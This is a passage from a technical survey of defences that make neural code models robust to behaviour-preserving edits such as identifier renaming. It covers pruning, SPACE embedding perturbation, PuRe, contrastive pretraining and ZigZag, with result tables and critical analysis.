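The label for "everything else" is by far the most common of the nine. In the largest of the three parts, it is the correct answer for 138,736 of 223,912 predictions, or 62%. If the test programs have a similar mix, a model that always answered "everything else" would have a clean accuracy of about 62%. Its robust accuracy would be the same, because the allowed edits never change the correct label.

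The experiment compared five architectures:

- LSTM reads the nodes of the syntax tree one after another.
- DeepTyper, from Hellendoorn and colleagues (2018), also reads a sequence, but has a layer that connects variables with the same name.
- GCN, GGNN and GNT are graph neural networks. GNT is a graph version of the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and it learns how many rounds of messages each node needs.

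Only the three graph networks can use pruning, and Bielik and Vechev reported the full method for two of them, GGNN and GNT.

Each prediction was tested against up to 1,300 random modifications of the code. The first 1,000 renamed variables and object fields or replaced constants. The other 300 combined renaming with structural edits, such as adding a parameter to a function, inserting dead code or wrapping an expression in an array and reading it back out. A prediction counted as robust only if none of the modifications produced a wrong answer.

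### Results when the model must always answer

The chain used here for the full method ended with a model that could not abstain, so the robustness score is ordinary robust accuracy. The last column of the table is the attack success rate calculated from the two accuracies.

| Model | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Implied attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Standard | 88.2 | 44.9 | 49 |
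| LSTM | Adversarial | 87.5 | 51.9 | 41 |
| DeepTyper | Standard | 88.4 | 52.4 | 41 |
| DeepTyper | Adversarial | 87.1 | 55.1 | 37 |
| GCN | Standard | 82.6 | 49.1 | 41 |
| GCN | Adversarial | 81.9 | 49.3 | 40 |
| GNT | Standard | 89.3 | 47.4 | 47 |
| GNT | Adversarial | 88.3 | 50.0 | 43 |
| GNT | Full method | 86.6 | 62.3 | 28 |
| GGNN | Standard | 86.7 | 52.1 | 40 |
| GGNN | Adversarial | 86.1 | 57.9 | 33 |
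| GGNN | Full method | 87.7 | 67.0 | 24 |

The counts behind the last row are in the log. The model got 22,033 of the 25,120 unmodified predictions right, and the attack broke 5,214 of those, or 23.7%. The other 3,087 predictions were already wrong before the attack.

Adversarial training alone helped some architectures and did almost nothing for others. The figures for standard and adversarial training are medians of three runs with different random seeds. GCN gained 0.2 points, much less than the standard deviation of its adversarially trained runs (3.1 points). DeepTyper gained 2.7 points, about the same as its standard deviation. The full method added 9.1 points for GGNN and 12.3 for GNT on top of adversarial training, much more than the standard deviations of their adversarially trained runs (1.5 and 0.5 points). However, the published command for the full method runs training only once.

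GNT gained robustness but lost 1.7 points of clean accuracy compared with adversarial training, while GGNN's clean accuracy rose. The full method also takes several hours to train, compared with about two minutes for the LSTM.

The full method improves robust accuracy on this test, but the accuracy is still low. Always answering "everything else" would score 62%, and all ten models trained without the full method scored below that. With the full method, GNT only matches 62%, and GGNN exceeds it by about five points. A constant answer is useless in practice, and both networks do far better than it on unmodified code. Still, GGNN's 67% could consist largely of "everything else" predictions that stayed correct when the input changed. Separate scores for each label would show whether it does.

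### Results when the model may abstain

Bielik and Vechev also tested the chain without its last model, trained to answer only when it could be right every time. GNT needed seven models for this and GGNN eight. GNT was right in 99.93% of the predictions it made, with a robustness score of 99.98%. GGNN was right in 99.80%, with a robustness score of 99.01%. Both abstained on about 70% of predictions for unmodified inputs.

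The robustness score counts an abstention as a success, and most of that near-perfect score comes from abstentions. The following shares of all predictions are calculated from a breakdown published by Bielik and Vechev. They do not add up to exactly 100% because the published figures don't.

| Outcome | GNT (%) | GGNN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original and after every edit | 26.4 | 23.1 |
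| Correct on the original, abstains after at least one edit | 2.9 | 7.3 |
| Abstains on the original, never wrong after an edit | 70.6 | 68.3 |
| Wrong after at least one edit | under 0.1 | 1.0 |

The abstaining GNT's robustness drops from 99.98% to 26.4% if we count only predictions that stay correct. An ordinary GNT with no defence scores 47.4% on the same measure. The abstaining model is right less often under attack, but it almost never gives a wrong answer. That may suit a tool that annotates code automatically, where a missing type does less harm than a false one.

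Of the predictions that GNT first got right, 90% stayed right under every edit and the rest became abstentions. For GGNN, 75.5% stayed right. Nearly all of GGNN's errors occurred where it had abstained on the original code and an edit then made it confident enough to give a wrong answer. An attacker can therefore defeat abstention, though in this test that happened to only 1.46% of the predictions on which GGNN first abstained.

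Some of the 30% that the models answer is easy. The training log lists 29,204 constants, or 13% of the predictions in that part of the data. The LSTM got all but seven right after one pass over the training programs. The type of `16` is obvious from the syntax tree, and replacing it with another number does not change that. If the test programs are similar, constants could make up more than a third of what the abstaining models answer.

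The few errors that GNT and GGNN made on unmodified programs all occurred because the programs contained structures that were absent from the training data and that none of the allowed edits could produce. Adversarial training had not prepared the models for these structures, since it covers only the edits its designers thought of.

### How much of the gain comes from pruning

Besides pruning the graph, the full method changes the loss used in adversarial training, lets a model pass difficult cases to a later one, and gives later models the earlier models' predictions as extra input. Isolating the effect of pruning would require training the same chain with the same loss on unpruned graphs, and the final paper doesn't include that experiment. In his lecture slides, Bielik credits the rise from 57% to 67% to "Refinement & Abstain" together, and the final results don't support a finer breakdown.

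An earlier version of the paper comes closer to showing how much robustness pruning added to the abstaining model. Bielik and Vechev trained GNT with some of the components switched off, always aiming for perfect accuracy on the predictions it made. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Components | Correct on the original (% of all) | Of those, correct after every edit (%) | Correct throughout (% of all) |
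|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 2.5 | 14.4 | 0.4 |
| Abstention and adversarial training | 2.0 | 28.9 | 0.6 |
| Full method | 24.1 | 95.9 | 23.1 |

Without pruning, the model could meet the accuracy target only by abstaining on almost everything, and most of the few answers it gave did not hold up under the edits. The full method's figures come from a chain of five models, which may explain part of the improvement. The chain probably does not explain most of it, because in the final paper a single model trained with pruning still answered 17% to 20% of the time. This is the best available evidence that pruning matters, and it suggests that the model needs pruning to give confident, stable answers on a useful share of the code. It does not show how much pruning helps when the model cannot abstain.

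The results in the same early version are a reason for caution about the size of the gain. That version used only 230 modifications per prediction and a shorter list of edits, with no added parameters or array expressions. GNT reached a robust accuracy of 83.8% with the full method, 29.5 points more than with adversarial training alone. In the final paper, the same comparison gives 62.3% and a gain of 12.3 points. Between the two versions, the undefended GNT lost about seven points and the defended one lost more than 21. A harder test would produce this pattern if part of the original gain had depended on the edits being mild. However, the attack was not the only thing that changed, because the LSTM's robust accuracy rose from 4.2% to 44.9%, which a stronger attack could not have caused.

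That change in the LSTM's score also weakens one argument for pruning. In the early version, Bielik and Vechev attributed the gap between the LSTM (4.2%) and GNT (54.9%) to graphs having fewer places that can affect a prediction. In the final version the gap was 2.5 points, and with adversarial training the LSTM scored higher than GNT. GNT had also learned to stop passing messages early, with half of its nodes using three rounds or fewer, yet it was less robust than GGNN. Having fewer inputs may help, but it evidently isn't enough on its own.

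Bielik and Vechev's adversarial training baseline sampled 20 random modifications per example, and a better search might have closed some of the gap without pruning. Bielik's slides report that adversarial training raised the F1 score under attack from 19.6 to 27.5 on a different task, describing what a piece of code does. The tasks and measures differ, so this shows only that adversarial training for code can achieve more than it did for GCN or GNT.

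An end-to-end sparse network, like the one Abstreiter, Bielik and Vechev proposed, could allow a direct test of how much robustness pruning adds. If the network is trained with a penalty on open gates, a researcher could set that penalty to zero, change nothing else, and measure the difference in robustness. Bielik and Vechev did not include that network in their evaluation. All the figures above come from the version that uses a solver, so they do not show whether learned gates would do better or worse.

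### How far the result reaches

The attack success rate of 24% is a lower bound, because 1,300 random attempts can miss edits that would break a prediction. Even if a prediction depends on a single name, the attempts can cover at most 13% of the possible renamings when the vocabulary has 10,000 names. Bielik and Vechev describe 1,300 as a high number, chosen to come close to the true count of breakable predictions, and it may be high for a small pruned program. A search that used the model's gradient or confidence might still find more failures. The bound is probably looser for the unpruned models, since random edits to a whole program often miss the parts that affect the prediction. If so, a stronger attack could either increase or reduce the full method's advantage.

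The test misses some failures because its label set is small. If renaming a variable made a model mistake one class for another, a programmer would see a wrong type, but the test would record no change because both classes fall under "everything else". DeepTyper was built to predict a much wider range of types, and robust accuracy on that task could be considerably lower.

Bielik and Vechev tested their method only on type inference, which may be unusually well suited to pruning. The type of a call often depends on little more than the function's name, so a local rule can delete most of the graph without losing the information needed to infer it. A vulnerability can depend on both a size check and a memory access far away from it, and a rule that preserved such connections might keep most of the edges. The method also requires a graph neural network, so it cannot be applied to the large language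 models now used for most work on code.

No published work appears to have replicated these results or applied the same method to another task. Later work has pursued the same aim with different methods. For example, *A Causal Learning Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Source Code Models* (2025) attributes part of the problem to spurious features, patterns that accompany the right answer in the training data without determining it. It uses causal learning to try to separate these patterns from the features that do determine the answer.

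## Training against worst-case changes to embeddings

Pruning needs a program graph, but CodeBERT and most later code models take a sequence of tokens as input. One defence for these models is adversarial training on the embeddings instead of the program's text. The model still receives the whole program, and the aim is to make its output less sensitive to changes in the vectors that represent a name.

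### Why embeddings are easier to search

Names are discrete, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that searching even short sequences of edits can make training impractically slow. An embedding consists of numbers (768 in CodeBERT) that can each change by any amount. The gradient shows which small change would raise the loss most, and a single backward pass can compute it, as it does for the network's weights.

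Let $\phi(x)$ be the matrix of embeddings for program $x$, with one row per token, and let $\delta$ be a matrix of the same shape that the attack adds to it. If $\delta$ is small, the loss changes almost linearly:

$$L(f_\theta(\phi(x) + \delta), y) \approx L(f_\theta(\phi(x)), y) + \langle g, \delta \rangle$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, and $\langle g, \delta \rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The length of $\delta$ is its Frobenius norm $\lVert \delta \rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Under this approximation, the perturbation of length $\epsilon$ that raises the loss most is $\epsilon g / \lVert g \rVert_F$, which points in the same direction as the gradient and raises the loss by $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_F$. The attack computes this perturbation directly from the formula, without trying any names.

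Adversarial training on embeddings therefore replaces the set of allowed programs with a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the original embeddings:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_F \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(\phi(x) + \delta), y) \right]$$

Since the loss is only roughly linear, the attack takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient $g_t$ after each one:

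$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \eta \, \frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t \rVert_F}\right)$$

Every step has length $\eta$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps the perturbation inside the ball. For example, if the perturbation's length has grown to 1.25 and the limit is 1, the projection multiplies every entry by 0.8. This procedure usually finds a harmful perturbation, but it may miss the worst one because the loss can have several peaks within the ball.

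### How SPACE adapts the method to code

Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, argue that perturbing every token is unsuitable for code. Changing a keyword's vector may amount to changing what the program does, so the original label may no longer be correct. Perturbing each position separately also gives one variable different vectors in different places, as if it were several variables. Their method, SPACE (Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Embeddings), perturbs only identifiers and gives every occurrence of an identifier the same perturbation.

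The following function uses the variable `n` three times, counting its declaration:

```c
int twice(int n)
{
    return n + n;
}
```

Suppose the tokenizer produces 13 tokens, one for each word or symbol. SPACE then trains on the function as follows:

1. It finds the identifiers: `twice` at position 2, and `n` at positions 5, 9 and 11.
2. It creates one perturbation for `twice` and one for `n`, both starting at zero. The other nine tokens, such as `return` and `+`, get none.
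3. It adds the perturbation for `n` to the embeddings at all three of its positions, does the same for `twice` at its one position, and runs the network. It then computes the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's weights and to each perturbation.
4. It moves each perturbation one step in the direction that raises the loss, and projects it back into the ball if necessary.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for a fixed number of passes, then updates the weights once with the average of their gradients.

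The averaging in step 5 comes from FreeLB, a 2020 method for training on ordinary text. With averaging, every pass contributes to the weight update, including the first, when the perturbations are still zero and the network receives the unmodified function.

The three occurrences of `n` share one perturbation, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients at the three positions. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and those gradients were (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Their sum is (3, 4), which has length 5, so a step of length 0.0005 changes the vector for `n` by (0.0003, 0.0004) at all three positions. If the gradients at two positions were equal and opposite, they would cancel, and neither would contribute to the attack. A real renaming is restricted in the same way, since the new name must appear in every place. In CodeBERT, sharing also reduces how many numbers the attack must search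 over for this function, from 13 × 768 = 9,984 to 2 × 768 = 1,536.

When the tokenizer splits a name into fragments, as it does with `index2dict`, the perturbation has one row per fragment, and SPACE copies the full set of rows to every occurrence of the name.

### Results on defect detection

Li, Wu and Zhao applied SPACE to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also takes the program's data flow (where each variable's value comes from) as input. In defect detection, the model classifies a function as vulnerable or clean.

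They call the dataset Defects4J, the name of a well-known collection of Java bugs. But they cite the 2019 paper that introduced Devign, a set of C functions, and their appendix describes C functions from projects such as QEMU and FFmpeg. The dataset's size, about 21,000 functions for training and 2,700 for testing, also fits the Devign data that Yang and colleagues used to test ALERT. The results below are therefore for Devign.

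SPACE raised CodeBERT's clean accuracy from 62.08% to 66.01%, and GraphCodeBERT's from 64.06% to 66.12%. Li, Wu and Zhao attacked only the GraphCodeBERT versions. They also trained several variants to find out which parts of SPACE matter. The table's last column is clean accuracy multiplied by (1 − ALERT's success rate).

| Training of GraphCodeBERT | Clean accuracy (%) | MHM success (%) | ALERT success (%) | Implied robust accuracy under ALERT (%) |
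|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.06 | 55.17 | 76.95 | 14.8 |
| Extra training programs with harmless edits | 63.47 | 56.24 | 75.91 | 15.3 |
| Random noise on all tokens | 64.41 | 54.89 | 74.75 | 16.3 |
| Worst-case perturbation of all tokens | 64.45 | 52.36 | 73.53 | 17.1 |
| Random noise on identifiers, shared | 65.08 | 50.27 | 69.54 | 19.8 |
| SPACE | 66.12 | 44.32 | 65.89 | 22.6 |

SPACE improved both clean accuracy and resistance to attack. The number of functions the model still classified correctly under ALERT rose from about 400 to about 610 out of 2,700, which is still poor for a task with two labels, since always giving the more common label would score at least 50%.

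The variants suggest that the choice of tokens matters more than the search for the worst case. Random noise on identifiers gave about two-thirds of SPACE's gain in robust accuracy and did better than a worst-case search over all tokens. Adding edited programs to the training data barely helped, but those edits were not chosen to fool the model. Li, Wu and Zhao did not compare SPACE with adversarial training on real renamings, a comparison that would have shown whether moving the search to embeddings loses any robustness.

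The undefended model's attack success rates, in the first row, probably come from an earlier experiment. Yang and colleagues reported the same rates, 55.17% for MHM and 76.95% for ALERT, against their own GraphCodeBERT classifier. For a simpler version of ALERT, they reported 71.98% and Li, Wu and Zhao give 71.89%, which looks like a copying error. If the rates were copied, the first row combines one model's clean accuracy with another's attack results. This probably has little effect on the comparison, because Yang and colleagues' model had almost the same clean accuracy (63.65%) and the success rates against the variant trained on edited programs are within about two points of the undefended figures. SPACE's advantage over that variant is 10 points under ALERT.

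All of Li, Wu and Zhao's results come from single training runs, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. Undefended accuracy also varies between laboratories. Yang and colleagues' undefended CodeBERT reached 63.76%, and against that baseline SPACE's gain in clean accuracy would be about 2.3 points instead of 3.9. The reduction in attack success has better support. Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, retested SPACE on CodeBERT and found that it lowered ALERT's success rate from 46.80% to 29.85%, though a defence based on voting lowered it to 8.74%.

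### Results on code search and question answering

In code search, the model ranks functions against an English description. Most of the six languages tested have tens of thousands of functions to rank, and the smallest set has about 4,000. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, in which each query scores 100 if the right function comes first, 50 if second, 33 if third, and so on. MHM and ALERT work only on classifiers, so Li, Wu and Zhao instead prepared one edited test set for all the models, using the three transformations that had done the most damage in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments. The table shows averages over the six languages.

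| Model | Training | Original code | Edited code | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Standard | 69.3 | 63.8 | 5.5 |
| CodeBERT | Worst case, all tokens | 69.5 | 64.7 | 4.8 |
| CodeBERT | SPACE | 70.2 | 68.3 | 1.9 |
| GraphCodeBERT | Standard | 71.3 | 64.7 | 6.6 |
| GraphCodeBERT | Worst case, all tokens | 71.5 | 67.1 | 4.4 |
| GraphCodeBERT | SPACE | 72.4 | 70.3 | 2.1 |

SPACE prevented about two-thirds of the loss from these edits, but on defect detection it lowered ALERT's success rate by only about one-seventh. The two results come from different tasks, and the tests also differ. ALERT searches for names that harm a particular model, while the edited search set is the same for every model. SPACE may therefore protect better against ordinary edits than against an attacker.

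A separate Python test replaces the names of a function's arguments with `arg_0`, `arg_1` and so on. SPACE raised CodeBERT's score on this test from 27.2 to 32.6 and GraphCodeBERT's from 35.2 to 41.3. These gains are useful evidence because the new names carry no meaning and need not resemble the old ones. But this test calculates scores differently from the main one, so we can't compare the two to find how many points the renaming took off.

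For question answering, the model reads a function and a question about it and writes an answer in English. Li, Wu and Zhao measured the answer's overlap with the correct one as an F1 score. SPACE raised GraphCodeBERT's F1 from 33.52 to 35.25 on Python and from 30.22 to 32.01 on Java. When they edited the code and renamed identifiers in the questions and answers to match, F1 fell by 4.9 points on Python and 3.9 on Java without SPACE, and by 3.5 and 2.7 with it.

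Restricting perturbations to identifiers made less difference to performance on unmodified inputs here. On Python questions, perturbing all tokens raised CodeBERT's F1 from 31.56 to 34.08, and SPACE reached 34.38. Much of this gain may therefore come from perturbing embeddings in general, which had already improved models of ordinary text.

### Whether a ball around an embedding covers real renamings

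SPACE trains on vectors in a ball around the original name's embedding, but an attacker has to use another name. The training directly covers a renaming only if the new name's embedding lies inside that ball.

The published settings make this very unlikely. For defect detection, Li, Wu and Zhao used three passes and steps of length 0.0005. The first pass has no perturbation and the third uses the result of two steps, so the network never trains on an identifier perturbation longer than 0.001. They do not give a value for $\epsilon$, but a limit above 0.001 would have no effect because the steps never reach it. For most of the code-search models, the steps were ten times shorter.

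These distances are tiny compared with those used in work on ordinary text. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran FreeLB with its original limits of 0.15 to 0.6. Those limits apply to a whole text, while SPACE's apply to each identifier. But even if a function contains 100 occurrences of identifiers, SPACE's combined perturbation is at most $\sqrt{100} \times 0.001 = 0.01$ long. According to *SemRoDe* (2024), a study of attacks that replace English words, even a perturbation of 0.5 is small compared with the distance between a word and its substitute. If names in CodeBERT are even roughly as far apart, the ball around `buffer` contains no other name.

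A larger ball would have its own problems. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) criticises balls of fixed radius because they often fail to match the geometry of real substitutions. One name may have close neighbours while another has none, so no single radius would suit both. A large ball also includes many vectors that belong to no token. As *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) points out, a model can fail on such vectors and still withstand every real substitution. Training against them could therefore use some of the model's capacity on inputs that no program can produce.

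In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) allow perturbations only in the direction of existing words, so each perturbation corresponds to a readable replacement. Performance on their tasks stayed the same or improved. SPACE restricts which tokens change but lets their vectors move in any direction. A version of Sato and Suzuki's method for code could direct each perturbation toward other valid names.

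SPACE can only change the values in existing rows of the embedding matrix, so no perturbation it makes, however large, can reproduce a renaming that changes the number of tokens. For example, `buffer` may be a single token, while `qmp_async_cmd_handler` splits into several. Replacing the first with the second adds rows to the matrix and shifts the later rows.

ALERT is a relatively favourable test for SPACE in this respect. It builds new names by replacing fragments of the old one, then keeps the 30 candidates whose vectors, as computed by the pre-trained model in context, are most similar to the original's. The MHM figure for the undefended model comes from a version of MHM that chose from the same candidates. Li, Wu and Zhao's defect-detection results therefore include no attack that could use names like `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, and SPACE's advantage could be smaller against such an attack.

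SPACE nevertheless reduced the damage from real renamings in every test, so the training must affect the model beyond the ball. One possible reason is that it makes the loss less steep. If a renaming moves an embedding by $d$, the linear approximation limits the resulting change in the loss:

$$|\langle g, d \rangle| \le \lVert g \rVert_F \, \lVert d \rVert_F$$

Training against a small ball discourages a large gradient $g$, and a smaller gradient lowers this limit for long moves as well as short ones. But the approximation becomes less reliable as $d$ grows, so the limit isn't guaranteed to hold for a real renaming. The training also discourages large gradients only weakly, because a perturbation of length 0.001 adds just a thousandth of the gradient's length to the loss. This explanation also doesn't account for why random noise on identifiers worked so well, since small random changes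 should raise and lower the loss about equally often. Comparing gradients before and after training would test the explanation, but Li, Wu and Zhao don't report this comparison.

### Removing the dominant direction

Another defence reshapes the hidden states without generating any adversarial examples. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, start from the observation that the vectors for a text's tokens tend to share one dominant direction, and that frequent words lie close to it. They suspect that this gives attackers a predictable target. Their method, PuRe, puts the final-layer vectors of one input into a matrix $X$, finds the dominant direction $v_1$ (the first principal component), and subtracts each vector's share of it:

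$$X \leftarrow X - (X v_1) v_1^{\top}$$

Fine-tuning with this step takes about 1.2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 2.6 times for FreeLB. On a set of movie reviews, PuRe raised the accuracy of BERT, an early language model, under a synonym-replacement attack from 6.32% to 30.37%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.09% to 90.88%. Removing the dominant direction alone raised accuracy under attack only to 10.27%, and the rest of the gain required an extra attention step that combines the token vectors. How PuRe computes the direction also matters. On a paraphrase task, accuracy under attack was 17.22% with a randomised approximation but 3.86% with an exact calculation. Wang and colleagues suggest that randomness makes successful attacks harder to find. If so, an attack that accounted for the randomness might undo some of the gain. PuRe helped the newer generative model Qwen2.5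 much less, raising its accuracy under the synonym attack only from 5.66% to 9.06%.

Wang and colleagues tested PuRe on eight datasets of ordinary text, and no published work appears to have tested it against renamed identifiers. The closest experiment on code is in *Isotropy Matters* (Diera, Galke and Scherp, 2024), which used whitening to even out the variation across all directions instead of deleting one. Without further training, whitening raised Code Llama's mean reciprocal rank for Ruby code search from 0.047 to 0.523, out of a maximum of 1. Code models' embeddings evidently have dominant directions that hide useful information, but Diera and colleagues searched only unmodified code. Abouzaid and colleagues later included a version of PuRe among three defences for Llama 3 8B, again on ordinary text.

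## Teaching a model to give equivalent programs similar representations

SPACE prepares a model for renamed variables by slightly shifting the vectors of names, without training it on renamed programs. A more direct approach is to rewrite real programs without changing their behaviour and train the model to represent each rewrite much like the original. Most methods of this kind use contrastive learning, which compares the embeddings of whole snippets.

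### Pulling equivalent programs together

An encoder such as CodeBERT puts a special marker before the first token, and the marker's final hidden state serves as the embedding of the whole snippet. Contrastive learning trains the encoder to pull together the embeddings of a function and an equivalent rewrite of it (a positive pair) and to push apart those of two unrelated functions (a negative pair). Without negative pairs, the encoder could minimize the loss by giving every program the same embedding.

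The most common loss, InfoNCE, works like a multiple-choice question in which the encoder has to pick out the rewrite from all the snippets in a training batch. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of snippet $i$, scaled to length 1, and let $z_p$ be the embedding of its rewrite:

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p / \tau)}{\sum_{j \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_j / \tau)}$$

The product $z_i \cdot z_j$ is the cosine similarity of two snippets. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a difference in similarity counts. At a temperature of 0.1, a rewrite with a similarity of 0.9 gets about 55 times ($e^4$) the weight of an unrelated function with a similarity of 0.5.

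InfoNCE assumes that every other snippet in the batch is unrelated, which is wrong when the batch contains two rewrites of one function. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, illustrate this with a batch of four snippets, where the first and last are the same function A. Each snippet comes with one rewrite, so there are eight embeddings:

| Embedding | Program | Positive under InfoNCE | All equivalent programs |
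|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 4, 5, 8 |
| 2 | B | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | C | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | A | 8 | 1, 5, 8 |
| 5 | A, variables renamed | 1 | 1, 4, 8 |
| 6 | B, rewritten | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | C, rewritten | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | A, `if` reversed | 4 | 1, 4, 5 |

Suppose the encoder is perfect, so that all four versions of A have the same embedding and unrelated functions have a similarity of 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the InfoNCE loss for embedding 1 is still about $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, because the loss counts embeddings 4 and 8 as negatives even though they are identical to its one positive. Moving them away would bring the loss close to zero, so InfoNCE rewards the encoder for separating a function from its own rewrite.

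The supervised contrastive loss avoids this by counting every version of a function as a positive. With $P(i)$ for the set of programs equivalent to snippet $i$ and $N$ for the number of embeddings, it is:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p / \tau)}{\sum_{j \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_j / \tau)}$$

For the perfect encoder, the loss for embedding 1 is again about 1.10, but moving any version of A away now raises the loss. The training program finds the versions of a function by giving each snippet an identifier computed from the original source text, so all rewrites of a function share the same identifier.

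### ContraBERT, CLAWSAT and CodeFort

In *ContraBERT*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) continued training CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on rewritten functions and comments, combining a contrastive loss, InfoNCE, with the usual pre-training task of filling in masked tokens. The CodeBERT version translated 59.0% of Java test functions into exactly the right C# when trained with both, but only 34.6% when trained with the contrastive loss alone.

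Liu and colleagues tested robustness by renaming up to eight variables in programs that each model had correctly matched with other solutions to the same problem. CodeBERT stayed right on about 40% of its programs and ContraBERT on 64.9%. ContraBERT's figure fell to 29.1% when variable renaming was left out of its training and the other eight operators were kept. Leaving out any other operator lowered it by at most 3.3 points. Learning to ignore reordered statements or dead code evidently did not teach the encoder to ignore names. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) later found ContraBERT less vulnerable than other models to renaming and reordering when the task was to identify a program's author. ContraBERT had been trained on both kinds of change.

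Random rewrites may be too easy to learn much from. *CLAWSAT* (Jia, Srikant and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a second, adversarial rewrite of each function, using gradients to choose the new name or inserted text that raises the contrastive loss most. The encoder is then fine-tuned for a specific task with adversarial training. To preserve more of what the encoder had learned before fine-tuning, *CLAWSAT* generates the adversarial programs once per pass over the data instead of once per batch.

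On Python function summarisation, CLAWSAT had an F1 score of 40.70 under attack, compared with 28.97 for ContraCode, an earlier contrastive method that uses only random rewrites. CLAWSAT also did better on unmodified code, with 42.12 against 36.28. With ordinary adversarial training in place of CLAWSAT's fine-tuning schedule, the same pre-trained encoder reached only 32.65 under attack, so most of the gain came from the schedule. The attack changed just one place in each program, so the test was fairly mild.

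Models that generate code need a different goal. If a prompt calls a loop variable `b` instead of `i`, a correct completion has to use `b` too, so the output should change along with the input. He and colleagues write this requirement, called equivariance, as

$$g(T(x)) = M_T(g(x))$$

where $T$ is the rewrite, $g$ the model and $M_T$ the matching change to the output. Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same.

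*CodeFort* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of robust training on CodeGen, an early family of code generators. It measured how often a model's code passed the tests under the worst of ten perturbed versions of each prompt. The best combination of methods trained the model on perturbed programs and made its next-token predictions agree between the original and perturbed versions at the tokens left unchanged. Averaged over three model sizes, this combination raised the pass rate from 14.79% to 21.74%. A contrastive loss on whole snippets was not part of the combination. On the smallest model, that loss raised the rate only from 7.52% to 7.79%, compared with 12.51% for the combination. A generator predicts each token from the hidden state at one position, but the contrastive loss constrains only the average over all positions.

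### ZigZag: features on which two classifiers agree

A network can also learn stable features without any direct comparison between a program and its rewrite. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust*, split a detector into a feature generator $F$, which turns code into a vector, and two classifiers that read the same vector. Their method, ZigZag, trains these parts in turn:

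1. Train $F$ and both classifiers on the original programs. The classifiers start from different random values, so they draw somewhat different boundaries between vulnerable and safe code.
2. Hold $F$ fixed. Train the classifiers to stay correct on the original programs but to disagree as much as possible on the rewritten programs that at least one of them gets wrong.
3. Hold the classifiers fixed. Train $F$ so that they agree on the rewritten programs.
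4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. The main experiment used eight rounds.

With $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the two predicted probabilities of a vulnerability, $L_c$ for the classification loss on the original programs $X$, $X'$ for the rewritten programs and $X''$ for the difficult ones among them, steps 2 and 3 are:

$$\min_{C_1, C_2} \left[ L_c(X) - \mathbb{E}_{x \in X''} |c_1(x) - c_2(x)| \right], \qquad \min_{F} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in X'} |c_1(x) - c_2(x)|$$

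A disagreement between the two classifiers indicates that a program's features lie between their boundaries, where a small change could flip a prediction. Step 3 moves the features out of that region without using the correct labels, so the classifiers could end up agreeing on a wrong answer. The only protection is that both must keep classifying the original programs correctly, which helps if a rewritten program's features end up near those of its original.

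SySeVR, a detector that examines groups of related statements, missed far more vulnerabilities when programs were rewritten. On a test set of original and rewritten C programs, it missed 68.1% of vulnerabilities without ZigZag and 19.2% with it, and its false alarm rate fell from 19.9% to 8.4%. Ordinary training on the same rewritten programs lowered the share of missed vulnerabilities to about 32%, which was most of the improvement on that measure. Training with ZigZag took 11.5 hours, compared with 4.7 hours for the ordinary training.

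ZigZag was trained on three of the eight transformations used to test it. It missed 18.3% of vulnerabilities on average under those three and 21.1% under the other five, so most of the protection extended to transformations it hadn't seen. But all eight came from one tool, Tigress. In one example, Tigress's function-splitting transformation also turned a `for` loop into a `while` loop and replaced named constants with numbers. If the other transformations had the same side effects, training had already included some of the changes made by the five unseen ones.

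### Invariant pretraining

InvPT, from He and colleagues, is the most recent of these methods and has the broadest published test. It continues training an existing encoder on code alone, without comments or descriptions. Six operators produce the rewrites. In the table, `p` is a condition and `B` is a block of code.

| Operator | Rewrite | Condition for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | Give every variable a random valid name | Each variable keeps one name throughout, and no two share a name |
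| `while` to `for` | `while (p) {B}` to `for (; p; ) {B}` | None |
| `for` to `while` | `for (init; p; inc) {B}` to `init; while (p) {B; inc}` | The body contains no `continue` |
| Expand `++` | `x++` to `x += 1` | `x` is a basic number, and nothing uses the value of `x++` |
| Expand `+=` | `x += e` to `x = x + e` | `x` is a basic number |
| Reverse `if` | `if (p) {B1} else {B2}` to `if (!p) {B2} else {B1}` | None |

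The rule about `continue` prevents a real error. Take this loop, which adds up the positive numbers in an array:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    sum += a[i];
}
```

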